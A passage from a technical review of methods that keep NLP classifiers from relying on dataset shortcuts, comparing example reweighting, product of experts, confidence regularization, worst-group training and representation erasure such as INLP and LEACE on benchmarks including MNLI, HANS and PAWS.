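Example reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by 1 − *b*(*y*), where *b*(*y*) is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the right label *y*. An example with *b*(*y*) = 0.9 counts a tenth as much as usual. The debiased focal loss in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) squares the weight, so the same example counts a hundredth as much as usual.

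Reweighting has little effect when the bias-only model gives the right label about the same probability on every example. Clark and colleagues added a token to MNLI hypotheses that usually ruled out one of the three labels but didn't indicate which of the other two was right. The bias-only model gave the right label a probability of about 50 percent on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal.

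Product of experts handles this case better. It multiplies the main model's probability for each label *c*, written *p*(*c*), by the bias-only model's, and rescales the results to sum to one:

combined(*c*) = *p*(*c*) · *b*(*c*) / Σₖ *p*(*k*) · *b*(*k*)

Training adjusts the main model so that the combined prediction is right. At test time, the main model is used alone. On the data with the ruled-out label, this method scored 77.3 percent when the token was random at test time, compared with 70.4 percent for reweighting.

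Multiplying the two models' probabilities makes sense for the same reason that the log-odds add in the equation earlier in this report. Under the same independence assumption, and with equally common labels, the true probability of a label is proportional to the shortcut-invariant predictor *q* times the label's probability given the shortcut alone. The bias-only model already supplies the second factor, so the main model does best by supplying *q*. In theory, product of experts should therefore lose only the accuracy that any model must give up to ignore the shortcut.

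In practice more is lost, because the main model gets a smaller gradient from examples the bias-only model already solves. For each example, the size of the gradient on the main model's score for the right label is proportional to 1 − combined(*y*), where combined(*y*) is the probability the two models together give that label. Suppose there are three labels and the main model starts by giving each a probability of one third. In ordinary training, the gradient would have strength 0.67. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.9, the combined probability is also 0.9 and the strength falls to 0.1. If the bias-only model gives the right label 0.05, the strength is 0.95. He et al. derive the limiting case, in which the bias-only model is certain and correct, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example.

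Training less on examples a shortcut can solve can still leave the shortcut in the model's internal representation. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reimplemented several of these methods and found that they made the shortcut more accessible in that representation.

### Why in-domain accuracy falls

Easy examples produce almost no gradient, so the training set effectively shrinks. Utama and colleagues found that a product-of-experts model on MNLI lost in-domain accuracy largely on the easy examples. When they put the bias-only model back at test time, in-domain accuracy and the poor HANS score both returned to BERT's usual levels.

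That test doesn't show how much of the loss was unavoidable. An experiment by Clark and colleagues comes closer to showing this, because they controlled the shortcut. They put a token at the start of each MNLI hypothesis that matched the label 80 percent of the time, then trained a small recurrent network in several ways. For comparison, they also trained it on data where the token was random and so didn't help predict the label.

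| Training | In-domain accuracy (%) | Accuracy with a random token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.5 | 69.4 |
| Reweighting | 82.7 | 75.4 |
| Product of experts | 81.3 | 76.3 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 77.7 | 76.8 |
| Ordinary, on data with a random token | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The last row shows what this network can do without the token. Any method that ignores the token loses about 7.6 points in-domain. The learned-mixin model (described below) loses 8.8, so the method itself causes only about one point of that loss. The second column shows the shrinkage more directly. With a random token, every method scores two to four points below the last row, although all the models had the same sentences to learn from. Product of experts also still depends somewhat on the token, since its two scores differ by five points.

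The loss is larger when the bias-only model predicts the labels better. In He and colleagues' experiments, product of experts lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 0.2 points with a bias-only model that was 52.5 percent accurate, and by 2.4 and 2.8 points with two that were about 66 percent accurate. Weaker main models lost much more. One that ignores word order fell from 72.2 to 56.3 percent when the bias-only model used the sum of word vectors, because the bias-only model had already learned most of what the main model could learn.

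Clark and colleagues say that an ideal method would stop a model from using the shortcut on an easy example but still make it solve that example by other means. One attempt at this is to mask the shortcut words within the example, which a later section covers.

**Learned-mixin.** The independence assumption often fails because other parts of the input can reveal when the shortcut is unreliable. Clark and colleagues built such a case by adding a second token that showed whether the first was informative. When the first token was uninformative, the product-of-experts model learned to cancel out the errors of the shortcut-only model it was trained with. Tested alone, it assigned the shortcut's label an average probability of only 22.5 percent, whereas an unbiased model would assign 33 percent.

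Their remedy is to let the main model decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each input:

combined(*c*) ∝ *p*(*c*) · *b*(*c*)^*g*(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) is a learned number that can't be negative. The method raised accuracy with a random token from 71.9 to 75.8 percent. But the model can also set *g* near zero and learn the shortcut itself, as in ordinary training. On a question-answering task with added distractor sentences, *g* averaged 0.13 and the method gained nothing. A penalty that forces the bias-only part to make definite predictions raised the average to 5.16. F1 with distractors then rose from 42.5 to 51.8, but in-domain F1 fell from 80.6 to 75.9. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the OOD test sets, so these gains are somewhat overstated.

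### Keeping the easy examples but lowering confidence

Confidence regularization, which Utama and colleagues introduced in *Mind the Trade-off*, trains on every example but asks for less certainty on the easy ones. It has three steps:

1. Train a "teacher" in the ordinary way and record its probabilities *t*(*c*) for each training example.
2. Flatten those probabilities according to the bias weight β, which is the bias-only model's probability for the right label.
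3. Train a new model of the same size to reproduce the flattened probabilities.

The flattened probability of label *c* is

*t*(*c*)^(1 − β) / Σₖ *t*(*k*)^(1 − β)

Suppose the teacher gives entailment, neutral and contradiction probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the bias weight is 0.8. Raising each probability to the power 0.2 (1 minus the bias weight) gives about 0.98, 0.59 and 0.50, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.47, 0.28 and 0.24. The new model should still predict entailment, but with about half the teacher's confidence. A bias weight of 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a weight of 1 makes each of them a third.

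Flattening never changes the order of the labels, so an easy example still trains the model toward the right answer until β gets very close to 1. Under product of experts, the same example would contribute little. This difference is probably why flattening does so well in-domain on MNLI. The HANS scores below are averages over five runs, and the MNLI test scores come from one run of each method.

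| Method | MNLI matched test set (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.6 | 61.1 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.7 | 69.1 |

On the MNLI development set, ordinary BERT and confidence regularization both averaged 84.3 percent over five runs. Confidence regularization also gained eight points on HANS (the paper's text gives seven), so it avoided the trade-off by this report's standard. The 1.6-point loss for product of experts comes from single runs, but Clark and colleagues measured a similar loss of 1.3 points on the development set. Another method reached the same HANS score as product of experts without that loss, so the data can't have made the loss necessary.

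On HANS, accuracy rose by 14 points on pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken piece of the premise, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". It rose by less than one point, from 72.4 to 73.3, on pairs where the hypothesis reorders words from the premise.

Part of the gain was also unrelated to the shortcut. Plain distillation, which trains a new model on the teacher's unflattened probabilities without any bias-only model, raised HANS accuracy to 64.4 percent, accounting for 3.3 of the eight points. Papers that compare a debiasing method of this kind with ordinary fine-tuning should therefore include plain distillation as a second baseline.

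When the shortcut was instead wording in the hypothesis alone, confidence regularization improved robustness less than product of experts but scored higher in-domain. On MNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, confidence regularization gained 1.5 points and product of experts gained 3.0. Their in-domain test scores were 84.1 and 82.8 percent, respectively.

On FEVER, confidence regularization raised in-domain accuracy from 85.8 to 86.4 percent and accuracy on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric from 57.9 to 60.5. Product of experts raised FEVER-Symmetric accuracy further, to 61.7, but lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.5 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also used product of experts on this task, but they gained 9.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric and in-domain accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0 to 86.5. One difference is that they trained the bias-only model and the main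 model together instead of one after the other. Whatever the reason, product of experts doesn't always lower in-domain accuracy, and a method's results on one dataset can depend heavily on its implementation.

### The failure on QQP

Confidence regularization does not work well on QQP. Utama and colleagues report accuracy separately for duplicates (pairs of questions with the same meaning) and non-duplicates. The last column averages the two PAWS scores, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50.

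| Method | QQP duplicates (%) | QQP non-duplicates (%) | PAWS duplicates (%) | PAWS non-duplicates (%) | PAWS average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 | 53.4 |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 | 55.4 |

Every method lost in-domain accuracy on QQP, nearly all of it on duplicates. Accuracy on PAWS non-duplicates rose sharply, but mostly because the models became more likely to answer "different". Product of experts gained 40 points on PAWS non-duplicates but lost 26 on PAWS duplicates, an average gain of seven points. Confidence regularization lost the least on QQP but gained only two points on average on PAWS.

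Utama and colleagues blame the training data. Word overlap alone is enough to solve almost 80 percent of QQP's training examples, and the bias-only model gives the right label a probability above 0.8 on 53 percent of them. On MNLI, it does so for only 12 percent. Most of the flattened targets for QQP are therefore close to 50/50 and give the model very little information about which answer is right.

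They tested this explanation by adding up to 2,500 PAWS examples to the training data, less than 1 percent of its size, and evaluating the models on 10,000 other PAWS examples. With all 2,500 added, confidence regularization scored 77.1 percent on PAWS and ordinary BERT scored 71.6 percent. Product of experts reached 93 percent on non-duplicates, but its score on duplicates fell steeply.

Confidence regularization does work better once the training data contain counterexamples, but most of the gain on PAWS comes from the counterexamples. Ordinary BERT scores only in the thirties without them. Adding the 2,500 examples raises its score by more than 30 points, and confidence regularization adds about five more. Collecting a few thousand counterexamples is therefore the better first step when it is possible.

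These results suggest that methods that act on whole examples need enough training examples without the shortcut. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a "cheating" word added to SNLI revealed the label on a chosen share of training examples and was random at test time. When the word was set to the correct label in 90 percent of training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points of test accuracy and product of experts lost at most about 5. At 100 percent, product of experts has no gradient to learn from, and every method can only guess. No one has established how many shortcut-free examples are enough, but running the bias-only model over the training set gives an early warning that there may be too few. That model confidently solved 12 percent of MNLI examples, which left enough others for a method to avoid the trade-off, and 53 percent of QQP examples, which did not.

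### When nobody knows the shortcut

Building a bias-only model normally requires someone to have noticed the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, avoid this requirement by relying on how quickly BERT learns shortcuts. They added a digit to 30 percent of MNLI's examples and made the digit match the label in most of those. Early in training, BERT scored 100 percent on test examples where the digit matched the label and almost 0 where it didn't.

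A model that has seen very little data can stand in for the bias-only model. Self-debiasing trains a copy of BERT on 2,000 MNLI examples for three passes, which makes it overconfident and 60 to 70 percent accurate on the rest of the training set. The method then uses the copy's predictions in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) also uses a weak learner to discover the shortcuts, then freezes that learner and trains the main model with product of experts.

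The small-data copy favours shortcuts. Across ten copies, accuracy was 79 to 85 percent on MNLI examples that word overlap solves and 56 to 59 percent on the others. It was also higher on examples whose label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. But 56 percent is well above the 33 percent expected from guessing, so the copy has also learned part of the task. The method therefore gives less weight to some examples that the copy solves by doing the task rather than by using a shortcut.

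The results fit this. With product of experts, self-debiasing scored 68.5 percent on HANS, about the same as the known-shortcut version's 67.9, but its MNLI score was 2.2 points lower, at 80.7. Confidence regularization again lost less on MNLI, scoring 83.9 percent, 0.6 points below ordinary BERT, and it reached 67.7 percent on HANS. On FEVER, confidence regularization improved both scores, from 85.6 to 87.9 in-domain and from 63.1 to 66.1 on FEVER-Symmetric. Product of experts still lost about ten points of F1 on QQP duplicates.

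To recover some of the in-domain loss, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten the small-data copy's predictions during training, so that easy examples count for more toward the end. With product of experts, this annealing gained 1.2 points on MNLI and lost 1.7 on HANS. When they let the easy examples return to full weight on QQP, the model's performance on PAWS returned to that of ordinary BERT. A model can evidently still learn the shortcut late in training, so annealing mostly exchanges robustness for in-domain accuracy.

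Self-debiasing is convenient, but a better argument for it is that suppressing only the shortcut a challenge set tests may leave others in place or encourage them. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four other entailment datasets. Confidence regularization aimed at word overlap improved results on two and slightly hurt them on two, while the version that did not target a known shortcut improved results on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. These gains are small, but they matter because improving only on HANS does not make a model much more robust.

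### Training for the worst group

Worst-group training changes the objective instead of using a bias-only model. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, with groups defined by the label and the shortcut. It needs a shortcut annotation for every training example. Just Train Twice does not need these annotations. It trains a model once, finds the examples that model got wrong, and trains again with more weight on them.

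Some of the examples a model misclassifies have wrong labels, and for strong models these can be the majority. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples, then swapped in up to 500 misclassified examples for each label. Accuracy on difficult out-of-distribution sets didn't improve (59.6 percent before and 59.4 after). They inspected 50 of the added examples and disagreed with the label on 54 percent, compared with 4 percent in ordinary SNLI data.

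Choosing the examples the model was most uncertain about worked better. Stacey and colleagues disagreed with only 24 percent of those labels. Accuracy on the difficult sets rose to 61.1 percent, and in-domain accuracy rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.8 percent. The out-of-distribution gain was significant over 20 runs but not over five. The effect is modest, but it required no change to the training procedure, which users of closed models usually can't alter.

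### Using gradients to find shortcut examples

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, look for shortcut examples in the gradients of a model that writes out reasoning before its answer. They compute two numbers for each training example. *A* is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on a validation set that the shortcut can't solve. *R* is the share of the gradient that comes from the answer and not the reasoning. With their settings, the example's weight is

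exp(−3 · [max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5)])

An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.8 gets a weight of about 0.12. The method also edits the gradients of suspect examples. It halves the part that comes from the answer and, if *A* is below 0.3, removes the part along the validation gradient. The second edit is odd when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, because the part it removes would have helped on the validation set.

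On three artificial tasks, the method raised accuracy from 19.4 to 87.9 percent on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Group DRO reached 36.0 percent and Just Train Twice reached 19.0 percent. Reweighting and gradient editing each reached about 40 percent when used alone.

This is weak evidence about language models in use. The network had 3.2 million parameters, about a thirtieth as many as BERT. The method also learns from 500 validation examples that all follow the true rule, while 70 percent of the 2,000 training examples follow the shortcut. None of the eleven baselines trains directly on those 500 examples, which would be an obvious comparison. Cao and colleagues also didn't measure in-domain accuracy, since their test examples all follow the true rule. A model that follows that rule would probably score worse on a test set with the same mixture as the training data.

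### From BERT to larger models

The problem these methods address also occurs in larger models, in a milder form. Gao and colleagues report that LLaMA 3.1, with eight billion parameters, scored about 92 percent on MNLI and 98.9 percent on the entailed half of HANS, but only 42.3 percent on the non-entailed half. That last score is far better than BERT's typical score on the same half, but still below chance. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with up to seven billion parameters on MNLI, FEVER and QQP. All of them were less accurate on the groups of examples where the shortcut fails. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, only the model that reasons before it answers departed from the general pattern of shortcut use.

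Stacey and colleagues' measurements show both the improvement and the remaining conflict. "Few-shot" means in-context learning without fine-tuning.

| Model | SNLI, in-domain (%) | Difficult OOD sets (%) | Easier OOD sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, all 550,000 examples | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, few-shot | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 examples | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
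| Gemini 2.0 Flash, few-shot | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10,000 examples | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |

After fine-tuning, the two larger models were at least 11 points more accurate on the difficult sets than DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with almost the same in-domain accuracy. Fine-tuning still lowered their accuracy on those sets by 5 and 11 points compared with few-shot prompting. The drop for GPT-4o-mini may be exaggerated, because Stacey and colleagues counted a set as difficult if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70 percent on it.

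The table also suggests that these methods would lose less in-domain accuracy in larger models. GPT-4o-mini came within a point of DeBERTa-large with about 10,000 training examples instead of 550,000. If a larger model needs so few examples, discounting the easy ones should do less damage. This is only an inference, because the figures for product of experts and confidence regularization in this section all come from BERT or smaller networks. A larger model also wouldn't reduce the unavoidable part of the loss, or help with a dataset like QQP, where so few examples contradict the shortcut.

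*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a discouraging result on larger models. It reweighted the training data of reward models to reduce chosen biases. Reward models score answers so that developers can train other models to write better ones. Accuracy on a benchmark's hard pairs of answers rose by about 14 to 16 points in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. But in one set of results, accuracy rose from 44.3 to 57.9 percent on hard pairs and fell from 87.7 to 71.7 percent on easy pairs, and the overall score dropped by about a point.

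## Which features can be removed without harming the task?

Removing a feature is harmless if the right answer never depends on it and the method removes nothing else. The first condition holds for stray punctuation but not for negation words. The second is harder to meet because most removal methods delete whatever correlates with the feature, which often includes some of the task signal.

Reweighting and similar methods change how much each training example counts but leave every feature in place. Removal is more drastic because it takes the feature out of the text or the model's internal representation, so the classifier can't use it on any example.

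### Necessary and irrelevant features

Joshi and colleagues, who also compared challenge sets for word overlap, argue that people call features spurious for two quite different reasons. They separate the two with a pair of probabilities about what would happen to the label if somebody edited the example. For a feature *xᵢ* and a label *y*:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would stop being *y* if the feature changed, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
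- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the label would become *y* if somebody added the feature, among examples that have neither.

With *Y*(·) for the label after the edit, these are

PN = *P*( *Y*(*Xᵢ* ≠ *xᵢ*) ≠ *y* | *Xᵢ* = *xᵢ*, *Y* = *y* )

PS = *P*( *Y*(*Xᵢ* = *xᵢ*) = *y* | *Xᵢ* ≠ *xᵢ*, *Y* ≠ *y* )

averaged over whatever else the text contains. "Changed" means replaced with a random alternative that fits the context.

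The film review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other director's name in it, and adding Spielberg's name to a bad review doesn't make it a good one. The name's PN and PS are both close to zero, so it is irrelevant. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Replacing "not" with "also" removes the contradiction, so the negation word has a high PN. Its PS is low, since adding "not" to a random hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call a feature like this necessary, meaning that it helps determine the answer but can't determine it alone.

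Word overlap is also necessary, though less obviously. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", reduces the overlap and removes the entailment. Only a near-synonym preserves the label. Joshi and colleagues had a language model fill in replacements for 20 randomly chosen examples and labelled the results themselves. They estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the first two estimates could easily be off by 0.1 or more, but both are clearly higher than the estimate for punctuation.

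Both probabilities are averages, and individual examples can be exceptions. A film's title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters when a review says the film was on a similar level to *Titanic*.

A robust model should give the same answer whatever the director's name is, but its answer should change when "not" is added or removed. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears needs to learn to interpret the word in context, which it can't do if the word has been erased.

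### Can a statistical rule pick out the features to remove?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a much stricter rule in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that tests language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. Even "amazing" shouldn't predict a positive review, because a competent reader knows it can follow "not" or be sarcastic.

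They also show how easily data break the rule. Suppose that "amazing" is equally common in both classes, but a person writing examples discards a negative one containing it with probability *r*. The share of positive labels among examples with the word is then

*P*(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − *r*)

so discarding half of them pushes it from 50 to 67 percent. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 67 percent and only becomes easier to detect. Their test for a two-label task compares the observed share *p̂* among *n* occurrences with 0.5:

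*z* = (*p̂* − 0.5) / √(0.25 / *n*)

A word seen 100 times needs a share of 65 percent to reach a *z* of 3, while a word seen 10,000 times needs only 51.5 percent. Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words above this threshold in SNLI, including "for", "to", "there" and "near". These slight imbalances affect a model's predictions. When they gave a fine-tuned model a single word as input, it assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for words with high *z* than for words with low *z*.

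This standard is useful for warning dataset builders about possible problems, but it is a poor way to choose which features to delete because it makes nearly every word in a review suspect. Gardner and colleagues say that using "amazing" is sensible if the only goal is to classify reviews accurately.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from edits instead of correlations. Let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been had some attribute *Z* taken the value *z*. Counterfactual invariance to *Z* means that a predictor *f* gives every such version of a text the same output:

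*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′

A sentiment model should pass this test when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Nobody can observe both versions of most real texts, so Veitch and colleagues work out what the definition implies for ordinary data. The answer depends on how the data arose:

- If the label shaped the text, as when a critic settles on a star rating and then writes the review, the predictions must be independent of *Z* among examples with the same label.
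- If the text shaped the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and a hidden common cause links *Z* to the votes, the predictions must be independent of *Z* overall.

The two conditions generally conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can discard information that the task needs. Some erasure methods fail in this way, as the chest X-ray results below show.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that neither rule implies the other. Each sentence in the grammar has three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "crispy and delicious".

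| Part of the sentence | Can changing it change the sentiment? | It predicts the sentiment on its own if |
|---|---|---|
| The food | No | reviewers like one food more than another |
| The linking verb, which may be negated | Yes | negation is more common in one class |
| The adjectives | Yes | words of praise are more common in one class |

"Pizza" can therefore predict the sentiment without affecting it. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it on its own. If exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, neither the verb nor the adjectives predict the sentiment alone, yet changing either one flips it. Eisenstein adds that such perfect balance is extremely rare in real language, and that neither rule separates "isn't" from "delicious", although most people would rather a model relied on "delicious". He concludes that any useful definition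 of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues agree, but object that both rules are wrong for necessary features. People's own answers change when "not" is removed, so a model shouldn't be invariant to it, and the label really correlates with it. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, but admit that this makes almost every feature in language spurious, since context can override nearly any word. PN is more useful in practice for deciding which features to remove. Before removing a feature, a practitioner can change it in a few dozen examples, have people relabel them, and keep the feature if many labels change.

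### How erasure works

Stray exclamation marks are easy to delete from a text, but removing the word overlap between two sentences requires rewriting them. Researchers therefore try to erase features like overlap from the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from the text and passes to its final classifier. They use three main techniques.

**Iterative nullspace projection (INLP)** repeats a simple step:

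1. Train a probe, a small linear classifier that predicts the unwanted feature from the representation *x*. Its weights form a vector *w*.
2. Subtract the part of *x* that lies along *w*, replacing *x* with *x* − (*w*·*x* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*. The probe now gets the same input from every example and is useless.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than guessing.

**Adversarial removal** happens during training. The probe learns to predict the feature from the representation, while the layers below it learn to minimise the task loss minus the probe's loss. This trains those layers both to solve the task and to worsen the probe's predictions.

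**Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE)** replaces the repeated probing with a formula. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear classifier can predict a feature better than a constant guess if and only if every group (the examples sharing one value of the feature) has the same average representation. One direction of the proof replaces each example with its group's average. For any of the usual convex losses, this can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If the averages are identical, the classifier now gets the same input every time and makes a constant guess, so it can't have done better than a constant guess on the original examples.

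Making the averages equal leaves a lot of freedom, and LEACE picks the linear edit that changes the representation least:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − mean)

Here *W* rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the feature, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a feature with two values, there is only one such direction. LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information.

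Erasing gender from BERT's last layer with LEACE lowered accuracy at classifying short biographies by profession from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. A measure of how differently the classifier treats men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

These guarantees cover only linear classifiers and, strictly, only the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from image models' representations of faces. Linear probes on new images then did little better than chance, but a small neural network still ranked a random face with the attribute above one without it 86 to 90 percent of the time. Erasure can therefore work well just before a linear classifier, but if it is done in an early layer, later nonlinear layers can still recover the feature.

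### Erasing punctuation and erasing word overlap

Joshi and colleagues used INLP to test whether removing a feature harms the task more when the feature is necessary for it. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of a quarter of MNLI's hypotheses, giving 90 percent of those the label "neutral". Their necessary feature was word overlap. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on subsets in which the feature and the label were unrelated, then ran INLP on its 1,024-number representation. After each round, they trained new linear classifiers to predict the feature and the task label.

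Erasing the punctuation had no significant effect on task accuracy. Word overlap took many more rounds to erase. At around 300 rounds, the probe's accuracy and task accuracy on the minority group (high-overlap pairs without entailment) both fell sharply, while accuracy on the whole development set fell less. Erasing negation had a similar effect, though task accuracy stayed higher than it did for overlap before dropping suddenly.

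One proposed explanation is that a model stores a necessary feature in combination with others. For example, the model must detect "not good", and anything that removes the feature for "not" also damages the feature for "not good".

A less interesting explanation is that 300 rounds of INLP delete a lot of the representation, nearly a third of it if each round removes one direction. A good control would delete the same number of random directions, and Belrose and colleagues ran such a control in an experiment on much larger models. They erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA and Pythia language models in turn, then measured how many bits per byte the models needed to predict text (lower is better). They also tried SAL, an older eraser that blocks linear classifiers just as completely but does less to keep the change small.

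| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

Deleting random directions did almost no harm, so the damage comes from which directions the eraser removed, not how many. Part of speech is necessary for predicting the next word, so this result is what one would expect from Joshi and colleagues' account. But the last two columns show that two methods that erase the same feature equally well did very different amounts of harm, so a drop in accuracy after erasure isn't a direct measure of how much the task needs the feature.

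### Balancing the data instead

If erasing a necessary feature does harm, the obvious alternative is to keep it and break its correlation with the label in the training data. To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on examples with a feature or only on examples without it, with equal numbers of each label, and tested it on the other group. Whether the training examples contained "!!" made little difference. But models trained only on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially the entailments, even though overlap was not correlated with the label in their training data.

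The two groups require different knowledge. Inferring that a place that was cold for "the whole week" was also cold for "the entire week" requires knowing that "whole" and "entire" are synonyms. Inferring that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place requires some knowledge of geography. Balancing removes the advantage of relying on overlap, but it can't teach a model anything that the examples don't contain.

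Balancing doesn't remove the feature from the representation either. The table shows how easily a linear probe could extract each feature after different kinds of training. The score is a compression ratio, meaning how many times shorter a description of the feature becomes given the model's representation.

| Training | Word overlap | Added punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced subset | 3.6 | 10.2 |
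| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 14.7 |

Every robust method made word overlap slightly easier to extract. A model has to represent overlap to handle it properly, which explains the odd finding in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that debiasing made bias easier to extract. Two of the methods made punctuation much harder to extract, product of experts made it slightly harder, and the focal loss made it no harder, so the results for irrelevant features only partly fit the theory.

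The result is clearer in experiments with artificial sequences of ten numbers. In one task, the label was 1 if the first two numbers matched, and the presence of a 2 was irrelevant. In the other, a 2 anywhere in the sequence reversed the label. As the researchers weakened the correlation between the presence of a 2 and the label, the networks encoded that feature less strongly in the first task but just as strongly in the second. Finding a shortcut feature in a model's representation therefore doesn't prove that the model misuses it, at least when the task requires that feature.

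### When the probe picks up the task signal

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP and adversarial removal can do serious damage even when the removed feature is irrelevant to the task, which should be the easy case. They attribute this to the probe that both methods depend on, which learns anything that helps it predict the feature.

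They prove that a probe often won't use only the feature's own direction, even when that direction is enough for perfect accuracy. A standard probe uses the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the task signal correlates with the feature among those examples, tilting the boundary so that it also uses the task signal increases that distance.

For example, suppose each person has a profession score and a gender score, and the training data contain the four points (1, 1), (−1, 3), (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The gender score is positive for women and negative for men, so it identifies gender perfectly. If a probe uses only that score, its boundary is at a distance of 1 from the nearest points. If it adds the two scores, the distance is √2 ≈ 1.41, so training selects the sum. INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which replaces the profession score with half the difference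 between the profession and gender scores. A woman at (1, 1) now has a profession score of 0, while a man at (1, −3), who started with the same profession score, has a score of 2. A classifier that uses only the profession score was fair before the erasure but now discriminates by gender.

Further rounds can only delete more. Kumar, Tan and Sharma tested this by applying INLP to classifiers that didn't use the unwanted feature, so correct erasure should not have changed their accuracy. On a version of MNLI with only two labels, contradiction or not, they used INLP to erase the negation feature. Accuracy fell to chance at every nonzero correlation between negation and contradiction. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60 percent. The tweets are better evidence because an author's gender has nothing to do with whether a tweet mentions another user, whereas negation is a necessary feature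 for MNLI.

Stopping INLP early can leave a classifier more sensitive to the unwanted feature than it was before the erasure. In an artificial task of spotting number words, the unwanted feature was sentence length. When the researchers stopped INLP at the first drop in task accuracy, changing the length moved the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before.

Adversarial removal fails in another way, because a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the feature has been removed. If the label and the feature agree on 80 percent of examples, a probe can predict the feature with 80 percent accuracy from a representation that contains only the label. A representation that has kept some of the feature can give the same accuracy. On MNLI, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation without eliminating it, and on both sets of tweets it made no significant difference.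 Adversarial training also caused a classifier that had not used negation to start using it.

The damage Joshi and colleagues saw might therefore have come from the probe rather than from the task's need for word overlap. They guarded against the simplest version of this problem by balancing their data, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that INLP reduced the MNLI classifier to guessing in every setting except zero correlation. But even with balanced labels, overlap could be related to other features the task needs, so Joshi and colleagues' result doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Testing LEACE on the same models would help distinguish them.

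### Erasing a feature separately for each label

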